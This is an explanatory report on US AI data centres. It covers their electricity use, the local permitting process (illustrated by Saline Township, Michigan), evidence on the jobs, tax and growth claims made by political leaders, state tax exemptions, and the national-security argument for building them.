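# AI data centres as economic growth and national strategy: the political case, the opposition, and the effect on siting, permitting and energy policy

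## What is an AI data centre, and who decides whether it is built?

An AI data centre is a building or campus of computers used mainly to train or run artificial intelligence models. Companies have built other kinds of data centre for decades, to store files and serve websites, and few people outside the industry paid them much attention. AI data centres are larger and use far more electricity. In the United States, where most of the largest known ones are located, national and state leaders promote them as a source of jobs, tax revenue and advantage over China. Many people who would live beside them object because of electricity bills, water use, noise, the loss of farmland and secret deals. The president and Congress are vocal in this dispute, but a township board, a state utility commission or a county judge usually decides whether a data centre is built.

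### What is inside

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres through satellite images and permits, counts a group of nearby buildings as one data centre if they have a shared owner or operator and hardware specialised for AI. That hardware is mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Some are used for training, which means feeding a model large amounts of data so that it learns a task. Others are used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. The site also has storage and network equipment, a cooling plant, transformers, and backup generators, typically diesel, in case the grid fails.

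A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), while a large AI site can draw more than 100, according to *Artificial intelligence*, an overview from the International Energy Agency (IEA). A megawatt is a rate of electricity use, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). The industry calls the largest sites "hyperscale". In *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid*, a briefing for the US Congress, Lawson, Parfomak and Offutt (2026) set a low threshold for the term of at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, though they add that some sites cover a million square feet. In the current dispute, the word usually means 100 MW or more.

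The equipment is also much denser. The IEA estimated in April 2026 that by 2027 a single rack of servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak electricity demand as 65 households. A rack can weigh more than a pick-up truck. Demand is fairly steady over a day or a year because these sites run round the clock, but the servers' load can swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second. This is one reason operators are installing batteries.

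Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat. Lawson and colleagues put cooling at about 40% of a data centre's electricity, citing a 2024 article by the consultancy Deloitte, but that looks too high for the newest sites. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes by default that, at peak, a Google or Amazon site draws about 1.2 times the power its computers use, which leaves about a sixth of the total for cooling and everything else.

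### What a developer looks for in a site

Electricity is the most important requirement for a data centre site. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) lists developers' priorities as large amounts of power, available land and faster permitting, with tax breaks still a key factor in most places. A campus can cover hundreds of acres, and one proposed in Pennsylvania would put 18 buildings on 700 acres. Sites also need fibre-optic lines to carry data in and out. Water matters most at sites cooled by evaporation, which consumes a lot of it. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same water and need much less.

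Builders take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, while power plants and transmission lines typically take several years longer. Much of the politics stems from that gap. A developer can buy ordinary grid power from the local utility, contract with a particular power plant that delivers through the grid, or build a plant on or beside the site (known as "behind the meter"). Most prefer to buy from the utility. By one count that Lawson and colleagues cite, a quarter of planned capacity would rely on its own plants, but only about 2% of that self-supply was running by mid-2026.

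### How much electricity a gigawatt is

Take a campus that draws 1 GW when everything is running, and suppose it averages 80% of that over the year. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7,000 gigawatt-hours, or 7 terawatt-hours (TWh)

The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Energy use in homes*. The campus therefore uses about as much as 670,000 homes.

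The 80% figure matters because developers often quote the size of the grid connection they have requested, and data centres may use much less. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, estimates that they use only about half of it on average, because of backup requirements and maintenance. At that rate, the same gigawatt comes to 4.4 TWh a year, or the use of about 420,000 homes. EPRI's rule of thumb gives 800,000 homes per gigawatt, and the IEA's gives a million. None of these is exactly wrong, because they rest on different assumptions about how hard the site runs and how much electricity a home uses. It therefore helps to know whether a gigawatt in a press release refers to the grid connection or to the power the site is expected to use.

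Sites of this size now exist. In November 2026 the largest operating one on Epoch AI's list was the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch estimated its size at about 1,037 MW, counting only the computers, compared with average use of about 800 MW for the whole city of San Diego. Epoch makes its estimates from outside the sites and expects about one in five to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach more than twice New Carlisle's present size in 2028.

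US data centres, including those not used for AI, consumed 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues project 11.8% by 2030, within a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. Worldwide, the share was 1.5% in 2025, and the IEA expects about 3% by 2030. EPRI estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 15–25% of data centres' electricity use so far. Local shares can be much higher than the national average, and data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity. The forecasts also depend on projects that may never open. In a May 2026 analysis cited by Lawson and colleagues, Goldman Sachs expected only 50–60% of the capacity due in the next year or two to arrive on time.

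### From farmland to building site

The order of decisions varies between states, and several often run at once. The usual sequence is this:

| Step | Who decides | Where the public can object |
|---|---|---|
| Land option | Landowner and developer, by private contract | Nowhere |
| Tax incentive | State legislature; sometimes a state agency or local council | Legislative hearings, council meetings |
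| Rezoning | Township, city or county board | Public hearings; in some places a referendum |
| Utility contract | State utility commission | Written comments; formal hearings, if the commission holds them |
| Interconnection | Utility or grid operator | Hardly anywhere; it is an engineering study |
| Air and water permits | Usually the state environmental agency | Comment periods and hearings |
| Construction | Local building officials | Complaints to officials, lawsuits |

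Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of about 2,200 people, went through most of this process in the autumn and winter of 2025–26. The developer Related Digital wanted to build a 1.4 GW campus there for Oracle and OpenAI. The township voted no, which is unusual, but the case is otherwise ordinary.

A developer usually begins by buying an option, the right to purchase the land later if the project gets its approvals. In Saline the site was 575 acres of farmland, and its owners wanted to sell. Neighbours often learn of a project late because local officials have signed non-disclosure agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, city, county and utility officials discussed a Microsoft data centre for over a year without public notice, according to *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics* (Tran, 2026). In Tucson, Arizona, officials signed a five-year agreement with Amazon that stayed hidden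 for two years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center rebellion is here, and it’s reshaping the political landscape*.

Tax incentives also come early, because they help determine which state gets the project. The 'Gander (2025) reported that the Michigan governor's office named them among the developers' reasons for choosing the state. Legislatures generally set these incentives statewide, so residents of one township have little say over them by the time a project arrives.

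Neighbours have the most power over rezoning, the local decision to change what an owner may build on a piece of land. On 10 September 2025 the Saline board voted 4–1 against rezoning. Two days later Related Digital and the landowners sued, according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*. They alleged exclusionary zoning, meaning that the township unfairly limited what owners could do with their land. The board settled rather than face a long court fight. The settlement, filed on 15 October, let the project go ahead in return for $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for a community fund, according to Planet Detroit (2025). It also tied the developer to a fixed site plan, ruled out expansion and barred evaporative cooling, which uses a lot of water, The Sun Times News (2026) reported. The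 board might not have won these concessions if it had simply voted yes, but the residents who had persuaded it to refuse had no part in the settlement. In February 2026 a judge denied a request by one of them, Kathryn Haushalter, to join the case.

The power contract went to the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities. On 31 October the local utility, DTE Energy, asked the commission to approve it without the usual public hearings, according to Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*. DTE argued that the data centre would cover all the added costs and that other customers' rates would not rise. The public submitted more than 5,500 comments without being able to read the full contract. In December the commission approved the contract with conditions, but without a contested case, the trial-like hearing in which other parties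 can test a utility's evidence. Michigan Attorney General Dana Nessel protested that she could not see the unredacted contract (Michigan Attorney General, 2025).

Interconnection draws much less attention. Before a big customer joins the grid, engineers study whether the system can serve it in the few hours a year when demand peaks, typically on the hottest summer afternoons and coldest winter nights. If they find a risk, the customer waits until someone builds the missing lines or power plants. The operator of the high-voltage network normally does the study for a site of several hundred megawatts, and the local utility does it for a smaller one. As of December 2025, no federal standard governed how these studies were done, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025).

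In most cases, the state issues air and water permits. At a state hearing on the Saline project's wetlands permit, residents raised concerns about the loss of wetlands and possible pollution from the cooling system, Planet Detroit reported. Such a hearing can change a project's design, but it is limited to the wetland and does not reopen the question of whether the township wants a data centre. By February 2026 building was under way, and Haushalter told a local television station that she could hear gravel trucks and reversing alarms from inside her house.

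### Why Washington has a small part

No federal agency had to approve the data centre itself at any point in that sequence. American law leaves land-use decisions, including where a data centre can be built, to the states, which delegate most of them to local governments. The Federal Power Act also reserves most decisions about where to build power plants to the states.

Some features of a data centre project require federal permission, according to the Congressional Research Service. A nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A private hydropower dam or an interstate gas pipeline needs approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). Building on federal land requires consent from the agency that manages it. Filling in wetlands usually requires a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers, though Michigan and one other state issue these permits themselves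 for certain waters.

State agencies also administer much of federal pollution law. Virginia had more than 660 data centres in November 2025, and its environment department listed 184 construction permits under federal law for their air emissions, most of them for backup diesel generators.

A president has limited power to speed up the construction of data centres. On 3 December 2026 Donald Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which streamlines federal permitting. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) points out that the act will affect power plants more than data centres, because data centres typically need no federal permit.

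States have much more power over their own towns. A recent West Virginia law forbids counties and municipalities to limit the creation of data centres "in any way", according to The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* (2026). It is less certain that Congress could impose a similar ban on the states. Congress could try to override state and local rules, which lawyers call pre-emption, by treating data centres as part of interstate commerce. But no court has ruled on whether data centres fall under that power, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report from September 2026. Congress also cannot order state officials to approve a project.

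### Framing

Because local and state governments make so many of the decisions, both sides work hard to shape how voters and officials see the question, which communication scholars call framing. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more prominent to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. A frame need not contain all four, and what it leaves out can matter as much as what it includes.

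Brian Walsh of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, told readers of The Philadelphia Inquirer that communities are missing out on "jobs, security, and opportunities", which Walsh blames on misinformation and radical environmental policy. Walsh implies that objectors have been misled and that the data centres should be built. Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Watch points to lost farmland, scarce water and rising electricity prices. Jones blames an expansion carried out with no forethought for the communities involved, and wants to stop it with a moratorium, a temporary legal halt on new projects.

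Walsh leaves out water, and Jones leaves out tax revenue. Walsh's coalition says data centres lower electricity prices, while Jones says they raise prices for everyone.

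## What prosperity do US leaders promise, and how much of it arrives?

Like Brian Walsh's industry coalition, the president and governors of both parties promise that places that accept AI data centres will be better off. Some of their figures are specific enough to test.

### The promises

On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate at the White House, a new company that would build AI infrastructure for OpenAI. The partners intended to invest $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion of it to start immediately, according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). They promised "hundreds of thousands of American jobs" and "massive economic benefit for the entire world". Trump said that day that the project would create over 100,000 jobs "almost immediately", Just Security reported. Neither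 figure separates construction jobs from jobs running the data centres.

Governors tend to be more precise. When Michigan won a Stargate campus in Saline Township, Governor Gretchen Whitmer promised 2,500 union construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on site and 1,500 more across the county. Her office's *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025) also described the campus as the largest one-time investment in the state's history and an opportunity for graduates of two nearby universities. In Louisiana, Governor Jeff Landry announced a much larger campus for Meta and presented it as validation of the economic strategy he had pursued since taking office, according to Hawkins's *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project* (2026).

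President Trump has made the broadest promise. On 31 August 2026 he posted that communities should refuse data centres only if they want to end up "backwards and poor". Those that accept would be "successful and rich, with far lower taxes and jobs all over the place". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump mocks data center opponents as wanting to stay ‘backwards and poor’* (2026) also quotes his warning about killing "the Golden Goose", to China's delight. In his account, refusal would make the town poorer and lose the country its lead over China. The claim about China is a separate argument. There is now a fair amount of evidence on each of the economic claims, which concern jobs, local taxes and national growth.

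### Jobs during construction and afterwards

Virginia has the longest record, because northern Virginia is the world's largest data centre market. In 2024 the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which audits state programmes for Virginia's legislature, estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state. Supporters of data centres often cite that number. When JLARC questioned the cost of the state's tax break in a later review, the head of Virginia's economic development agency responded by citing the 74,000 jobs, Virginia Business reported.

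About 59,000 of the 74,000 jobs come from construction and 15,000 from operations, according to JLARC's slides on the study. Industry representatives told the auditors that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction, which lasts 12 to 18 months. Afterwards it has about 50 full-time workers, about half of them contractors, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024).

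The 74,000 also includes indirect jobs, which economists estimate rather than count. They use an input-output model, a table of how much each industry buys from every other. The analyst enters what a data centre spends, and the model estimates how many jobs that spending supports among suppliers, then among the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their pay. The method is useful for tracing where money goes, but it does not compare the county with what would have happened without the data centre, so it does not account for workers who moved from other local jobs.

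A newer report, the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026), lists direct and modelled jobs separately. In fiscal year 2025, companies eligible for the state's tax break reported 9,395 direct jobs, and a model estimated another 22,107, about 70% of the combined total. The companies added 1,610 direct jobs that year and invested $48.6 billion, or about $30 million for each new job. The state did not check the companies' figures.

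Virginia's figures also provide a rough check on Stargate's promise of "hundreds of thousands" of jobs. Companies there reported $37 billion of investment over fiscal years 2022 and 2023, or about $18.5 billion a year. If spending at that rate supported the 59,000 construction-phase jobs, Stargate's planned $125 billion a year would support about 400,000. That is probably too high, because a larger share of spending on AI sites goes to chips, and a smaller share to construction, than at older data centres. Still, the promise is not absurd for the construction period if it includes jobs at suppliers and at the shops where builders spend their wages, though most of those jobs would end when construction did.

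The Saline project costs more than $7 billion, and Whitmer's figure of 450 permanent jobs on site works out to more than $15 million per job. By comparison, General Motors announced a $7 billion investment in two Michigan factories in 2022 and promised 4,000 workers, according to Bridge Michigan. That is $1.75 million per worker. The Saline developers repeated the job figures in April 2026, when they announced that they had secured financing and that major construction was under way, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township data center* (2026).

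### What happens to a county's employment

None of this shows whether a county gains jobs it would not otherwise have had. That is hard to measure because developers choose places with good power, land and fibre, which are often growing already. Hicks, in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, complained that published work was mostly description and input-output models, with almost no attempt to isolate cause and effect. Three research teams have since tried to do so and reached different answers.

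Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that got a large data centre with places where a developer announced one and then cancelled. The idea is that both had what developers wanted. They used about 1,500 facilities, 52 cancelled projects and employment data from 2003 to 2024. In the first decade after a large data centre opened, data-processing employment rose by 56%, and telecommunications employment by 43%. Those are large percentages of small numbers: in a typical county they come to roughly 100–200 jobs. Wages did not change, while home prices rose 2–5%, according to Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*. The comparison group of 52 is small, and the researchers have already revised their results once after expanding the sample. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, the think tank that published the summary, though the conclusions are hardly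 flattering to them.)

Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng found bigger effects. They tracked counties before and after their first data centre opened and compared them with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term. The increase was 4.1% in metropolitan counties, but the effects on jobs and wages in less populous counties were negligible (Yue and Zeng 2026, *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*). They suggest that a city already has the contractors, equipment suppliers and skilled workers that a data centre needs, so more of the spending stays there. In a metropolitan county with 50,000 jobs, 4.1% would be about 2,000 jobs, ten times Bahar and Wright's upper figure. The gap is partly because Bahar and Wright's figure covers only the industries closest to data centres. It may also be partly because the counties that got data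 centres would have grown faster anyway.

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, tried to remove that problem with a statistical technique called instrumental variables. They predicted each county's data centre growth by combining the growth of data centres abroad with two things that local officials could not have influenced: how near the county was to older long-distance fibre lines, and its share of the country's urban college-educated population in 1980. Between 1995 and 2020, each roughly 2.7-fold rise in a county's data centre revenue went with 3.9% more employment. The effect on construction jobs was strongest in the early years and then mostly faded.

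There are reasons to doubt the 3.9% estimate. Counties with many graduates in 1980 have grown for many reasons besides data centres. One of the paper's checks implies that ever having a data centre raised a county's total employment by more than 17%, which is hard to believe of an industry that accounts for less than 1% of county jobs. When the researchers compared counties only with others in the same state, the estimate fell to 2.6%, and they could no longer distinguish it from zero. The gains in data-processing jobs and the number of businesses held up in that comparison.

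Taken together, the studies suggest that data centres modestly increase employment, mainly in and around cities. Most of the data centres studied were ordinary ones, far smaller than the campuses now being built. A 5 GW site might create more jobs for a county than any of them did, and Yue and Zeng found larger gains where several data centres opened within five years. But developers are putting many of the new campuses on farmland, where the record of job growth is weakest, and "jobs all over the place" does not fairly describe what rural counties have received so far.

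### Lower local taxes

Trump's promise of lower taxes has a real example in Loudoun County, Northern Virginia, which has the largest concentration of data centres in the country. The data centres pay property tax on their land and buildings and a separate tax on their equipment. They use few county services, partly because they add few pupils to the schools. The county receives $26 in tax for every dollar of services it provides to them, according to county figures in Bacon's Rebellion's *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners*.

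Loudoun's property tax rate fell from $1.145 per $100 of assessed value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to county figures that the Committee to Unleash Prosperity, a group that campaigns for lower taxes, reprinted. County staff expected the average homeowner to owe $6,280 in 2025. At the 2016 rate, the bill for the same house would have been about $8,900. Data centres probably explain much of the difference, but not all of it, because when house prices rise a county can raise the same money at a lower rate. Royal Examiner reported that the county expected $1.3 billion from the industry in 2027.

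This revenue makes Loudoun dependent on one industry. Data centres supplied 38% of the county's general fund revenue, which pays for most everyday services, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Some of that money comes from a tax on equipment that loses value quickly, so companies must keep buying replacements to sustain it. If they bought less, the county would have to cut services or raise homeowners' bills. In its presentation *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), a local civic group calls for the county to stop the rise in "data center tax dependence" and use the excess revenue to reduce debt. The county has already paused its long run of rate cuts, keeping the rate at $0.805 for 2026. Officials expected higher property values to raise the average homeowner's bill by about $141, partly offset by a cut in the vehicle tax, according to Blue Ridge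 Leader.

Few places should expect Loudoun's results. JLARC found that data centres supplied between less than 1% and 31% of local revenue in the five Virginia localities with mature data centre markets. The share depends on how many data centres a locality has and how heavily it taxes them. Some localities sharply cut their tax on computer equipment to attract the industry, which can give away much of the revenue they wanted from it.

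### National growth

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year. Business investment grew at 12.7%, and the part of it spent on information-processing equipment grew at 37.4%, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). Trump told reporters that the country was doing "unbelievably well". He has also cited AI investment's contribution to growth to argue against state regulation of the industry, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*.

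How can AI investment be enormous and still, as that headline has it, add basically zero? The answer lies in how statisticians calculate gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company building a data centre spends $300 million on American construction and $700 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $1 billion, but that figure includes $700 million of foreign production, which statisticians subtract as imports. GDP therefore rises by $300 million. The subtraction does not mean that imports harm the economy.

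AI investment also has to keep rising to keep adding to GDP growth, because growth is the change in GDP from one year to the next. If the company spends another $1 billion in the same way next year, GDP stays at its higher level, but the project adds nothing to growth.

Imports offset a large part of AI investment's contribution to US economic growth. AI-related products made up 23% of US imports in 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis study that Fortune (2026) described. Goldman Sachs concluded that AI investment added "basically zero" to growth that year. Three economists at the Federal Reserve Board reached a higher figure for early 2026. They added up investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computers, adjusted for trade, and estimated that AI contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% annual growth rate in the first quarter, according to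 Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). That is about a third of the quarter's growth. AI's share would have been more than half without the 0.45 points subtracted for net imports of computers and parts.

The Fed figure may be too high, because the national accounts have no separate category for AI and the estimate therefore includes ordinary office computers and unrelated software. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, say that their method makes strong assumptions, and they found that the net contribution varied considerably from quarter to quarter. Even so, a net contribution of zero looks too low for 2026. Claims that AI accounts for half of US growth usually don't subtract imports. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that technology investment equalled 50.2% of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but stated that this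 was before subtracting imports.

Dean Baker, a left-leaning economist, argues that AI is taking construction workers and equipment away from other projects, and points out that investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Baker (2026), *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, also attributes the quarter's strong consumer spending largely to AI-driven gains in share prices, which could reverse. Housing investment fell by 3.3% in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, blamed data centres for squeezing out home building, while Wiseman blamed high mortgage rates. Both could be right if AI borrowing has pushed up interest rates, which Baker describes as a common view but is not sure is true.

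The larger hope is that AI will make the whole economy more productive, which would matter much more than the construction boom. As of July 2026, Soto and colleagues did not see this in the national data. Productivity had grown somewhat faster in the industries most exposed to AI, but the trends had not clearly diverged, and the researchers noted that such gains often arrive years after the investment. If the gains do arrive, they will go to whoever uses the technology, whether or not their town hosts a data centre.

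### The taxes that states give up

Thirty-seven states offer data centres tax exemptions, most of them from sales tax, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). A qualifying data centre is spared the sales tax that an ordinary business pays on computers, and it may buy billions of dollars' worth and replace them every five years or so. The cost to the state therefore grows with the industry, often by more than lawmakers expected.

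In the most striking case, Texas, official analyses predicted "no significant fiscal impact" when legislators created the state's exemption in 2013 and expanded it in 2015. The state now puts the lost revenue at about $3.3 billion, Warner and Thornton (2026) reported after a Senate hearing in July 2026. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, gives that figure as the projection for the two-year 2028–2029 budget period, though it sometimes appears without a time period. A separate state forecast from 2025 put the loss over the following two years at $3.2 billion, which officials have since acknowledged was almost certainly too low.

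Texas grants the exemption in return for jobs and can reclaim the money if they are not created. By July 2026 the state had audited only 20 of the 138 data centres in the programme, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Six of the 20 (30%) had broken the terms, and at least four of those six had failed to create the required jobs. The share of all 138 in breach is unknown, and it may be lower than 30% if auditors started with the most doubtful cases.

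Virginia's exemption saved companies $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2024 and $1.9 billion the year after. LeRoy and Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks corporate subsidies, have been among the main critics of such deals, and Hicks calls their 2025 analysis particularly well investigated. Lawmakers in 25 states introduced bills in 2026 to end or limit the exemptions, and six of those bills passed, according to the advocacy group Every Texan's *Testimony to Senate Finance Committee on Data Centers* (2026). Maine went furthest by barring all state tax incentives for data centres. The Virginia Senate proposed ending the state's exemption in its version of the budget, and the Loudoun County Democratic Committee backed the proposal in its *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. In Texas, Warner and Thornton expect repeal to be a major issue in the 2027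 session.

### Would the projects go to another state?

The industry replies that states are not losing this money, because if Virginia taxed servers, companies would put them in Ohio or Georgia and Virginia would collect no tax from them at all. Data centre representatives unanimously told JLARC that letting the exemption expire would make it harder to attract new sites and keep existing ones. Most states that compete with Virginia have similar exemptions.

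Virginia's estimate of the net gain from its tax exemption depends heavily on this argument. The state's tax department estimates that the investments of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 will generate $5.35 billion in state and local tax over overlapping five-year periods, or $2.11 billion after subtracting $3.23 billion in exemptions. Following a 2019 JLARC study, it assumes that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Virginia would then have kept a tenth of the $5.35 billion and collected sales tax on a tenth of the purchases, for a total of $0.86 billion. On that assumption, the exemption leaves state and local governments about $1.25 billion better off.

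The 90% is doing nearly all the work. If a different share of the investment depends on the exemption, the revenue without it is:

(1 − share that would leave) × ($5.35 billion + $3.23 billion)

| Share that would leave without the exemption | Revenue with the exemption | Revenue without it | Gain or loss from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (the department's assumption) | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | Gain of $1.3 billion |
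| 75% | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | About zero |
| 50% | $2.1 billion | $4.3 billion | Loss of $2.2 billion |

Virginia breaks even only if about three-quarters of the investment would go elsewhere without the exemption. Even that calculation favours the exemption, because it counts existing jobs as saved, on the theory that a data centre might close without new equipment, and leaves out any extra incentives from local governments. Local governments receive about two-thirds of the estimated revenue, so the policy can benefit a county greatly while doing much less for the state budget.

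Bahar and Wright think tax breaks matter much less for the largest sites than the 90% figure suggests. They found that in counties with hyperscale data centres, state incentives came to about 2% of construction investment, and companies chose locations for their power, land and fibre. For colocation sites, where a landlord rents space to other companies, incentives came to 62% of investment and may well affect where companies build, but these sites create the fewest jobs.

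A saving of 2% on a $10 billion project is $200 million, which could still settle the choice between two otherwise equal sites. So the Brookings result does not rule out the industry's argument. But suitable sites with a gigawatt of power available soon are scarce, and a company that has found one is unlikely to give it up for a small saving. Much of the testimony supporting the industry's argument also comes from companies that receive the money. A figure as high as 90% seems hard to justify for hyperscale sites, though it may be closer to the truth for smaller ones.

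The best test would be for one large state to repeal its tax exemption while its neighbours kept theirs. Maine's data centre industry is too small to be a good substitute; a recent statewide dispute there centred on a single $550 million project at a closed mill. Until a larger state tries it, each legislature has reason to fear going first. This can keep exemptions in place even if the states as a whole would be better off without them, because a data centre that moves from Virginia to Ohio for a tax break adds nothing to the country's total.

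### Meta in Louisiana

The promises are largest in Richland Parish, in rural north-east Louisiana (a parish is equivalent to a county). Meta first planned a $10 billion campus there with at least 500 permanent jobs, and the state expected more than 1,000 indirect ones, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion AI-Optimized Data Center*. In July 2026 Meta raised its commitment to more than $50 billion for a campus that would have 5 GW of computing capacity, 7,500 construction jobs and 1,000 permanent ones, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*. Trump has held up a picture comparing the site's size with Manhattan's, which Fortune (2026) published with its report on the expansion.

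A 2024 state law, Act 730, helped bring the project to Louisiana, according to Mckendry (2026), in *Louisiana Democrats helped bring Meta to the state. Some regret their votes*. Meta will pay no state or local sales tax on the campus's equipment for 20 years. Before the expansion, the news site Sherwood News estimated what that was worth on about $35 billion of AI chips, at a combined sales tax rate of 9.56%, as Fortune (2026) reported:

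$35 billion × 9.56% ≈ $3.3 billion

$3.3 billion ÷ 500 permanent jobs ≈ $6.7 million per job

| | Original plan | After the July 2026 expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Announced investment | $10 billion | More than $50 billion |
| Permanent jobs | 500 or more | 1,000 |
| Investment per permanent job | About $20 million | More than $50 million |
| Estimated sales tax break | $3.3 billion, on $35 billion of chips | No official total |
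| Sales tax break per permanent job | About $6.7 million | $3.3 million if Meta bought no more chips |

The subsidy and job figures don't match exactly, because $35 billion of chips is already far more than the whole investment first announced. The $3.3 million in the last column is almost certainly too low, since a bigger campus needs more chips. Neither figure includes the replacements that Meta will buy over 20 years, which are also free of sales tax. Adding the 1,000 indirect jobs to the original 500 would lower the cost to about $2.2 million per job, though the indirect jobs are estimates.

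The permanent jobs should be well paid, since Meta promised average pay of at least 150% of the state average, or roughly $93,000 a year. At that salary, $6.7 million would pay one worker for about 72 years. But Louisiana would not necessarily have had $3.3 billion to spend on something else, because if Meta had gone to another state, there would have been no chips in Richland Parish to tax. The $3.3 billion is better understood as the price of the deal, and whether it was too high depends on how many other places could have offered Meta that much land and electricity.

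Besides sales tax, the deal covers property tax, which is the main way Loudoun's residents benefit from data centres. For the second phase of the campus, Meta can get 60% off its property tax by 2032 if it creates 300 permanent jobs at the promised pay, and 80% off if it creates 500, according to KPEL. Richland Parish's share of the tax therefore falls as Meta hires more people, though even a fifth of a very large bill could be a lot of money for a rural parish.

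Landry wants to use the arrangement as a model for other projects, and many Louisiana officials hope that data centres will reverse decades of population decline. Residents of two mostly Black towns near the site fear that the jobs are not reaching them, according to Mahoney (2026), in *Meta's Data Center Will Be the Biggest in the U.S*. Some of the Democrats who voted for Act 730 now regret it or wish that they had examined it more closely. The state's fiscal office told them at the time that it could not estimate the cost. By September 2026 companies had announced $81.6 billion of data centre investment under the exemption, but Louisiana had still not published the total revenue it was giving up, according to Direct Message News' *Louisiana just locked in $81.6 billion in announced data center investment* (2026).

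## Why do US leaders call data centres a matter of national security, and does the argument hold?

Leaders of both parties say the United States needs data centres because it is competing with China to develop the most powerful AI. President Joe Biden made this argument in his last week in office, and Donald Trump has made it ever since. If they are right, a town that would gain few jobs and little tax revenue from a data centre might still have a reason to accept one.

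### From Biden's order to Trump's plan

On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed an order to lease federal land for gigawatt-scale AI data centres. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) called building them at home a "national security imperative" and said AI was "too important to be offshored". Domestic sites would help keep powerful systems away from adversaries, and the United States would not have to depend on other countries' computers.

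The White House's order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), required developers on federal land to secure enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, and to pay for the power plants and lines. Biden's fact sheet added that they would pay workers the prevailing wage, the usual local rate for a trade. Data centres should also have "strong community support", and officials were to favour sites near communities that wanted to host one.

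Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025. The White House criticised its "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements" in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). But Trump kept Biden's reason for building. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), released the same day, opens with a quotation in which Trump uses the same phrase, "national security imperative", to describe "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

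The plan's infrastructure chapter, which the policy database AGORA reprints in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), begins with electricity. It contrasts American energy capacity, stagnant since the 1970s, with China's fast-growing grid, and blames environmental permitting for making it "almost impossible" to build quickly enough. This is a complete frame in Entman's sense because it identifies a problem (slow construction), a cause (regulation) and a remedy (fewer reviews). The chapter does not mention the people who would live beside the sites.

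Biden and Trump both wanted to use federal land, shorten environmental reviews and encourage nuclear and geothermal power. They differed most over fossil fuels. Trump's plan favours "dispatchable" power, which operators can turn up on demand, and would keep old plants from closing early. The order that replaced Biden's covers, among other things, equipment for gas and coal plants, according to the Federal Register. On labour, Biden set conditions on pay, while Trump's plan offers training and apprenticeships.

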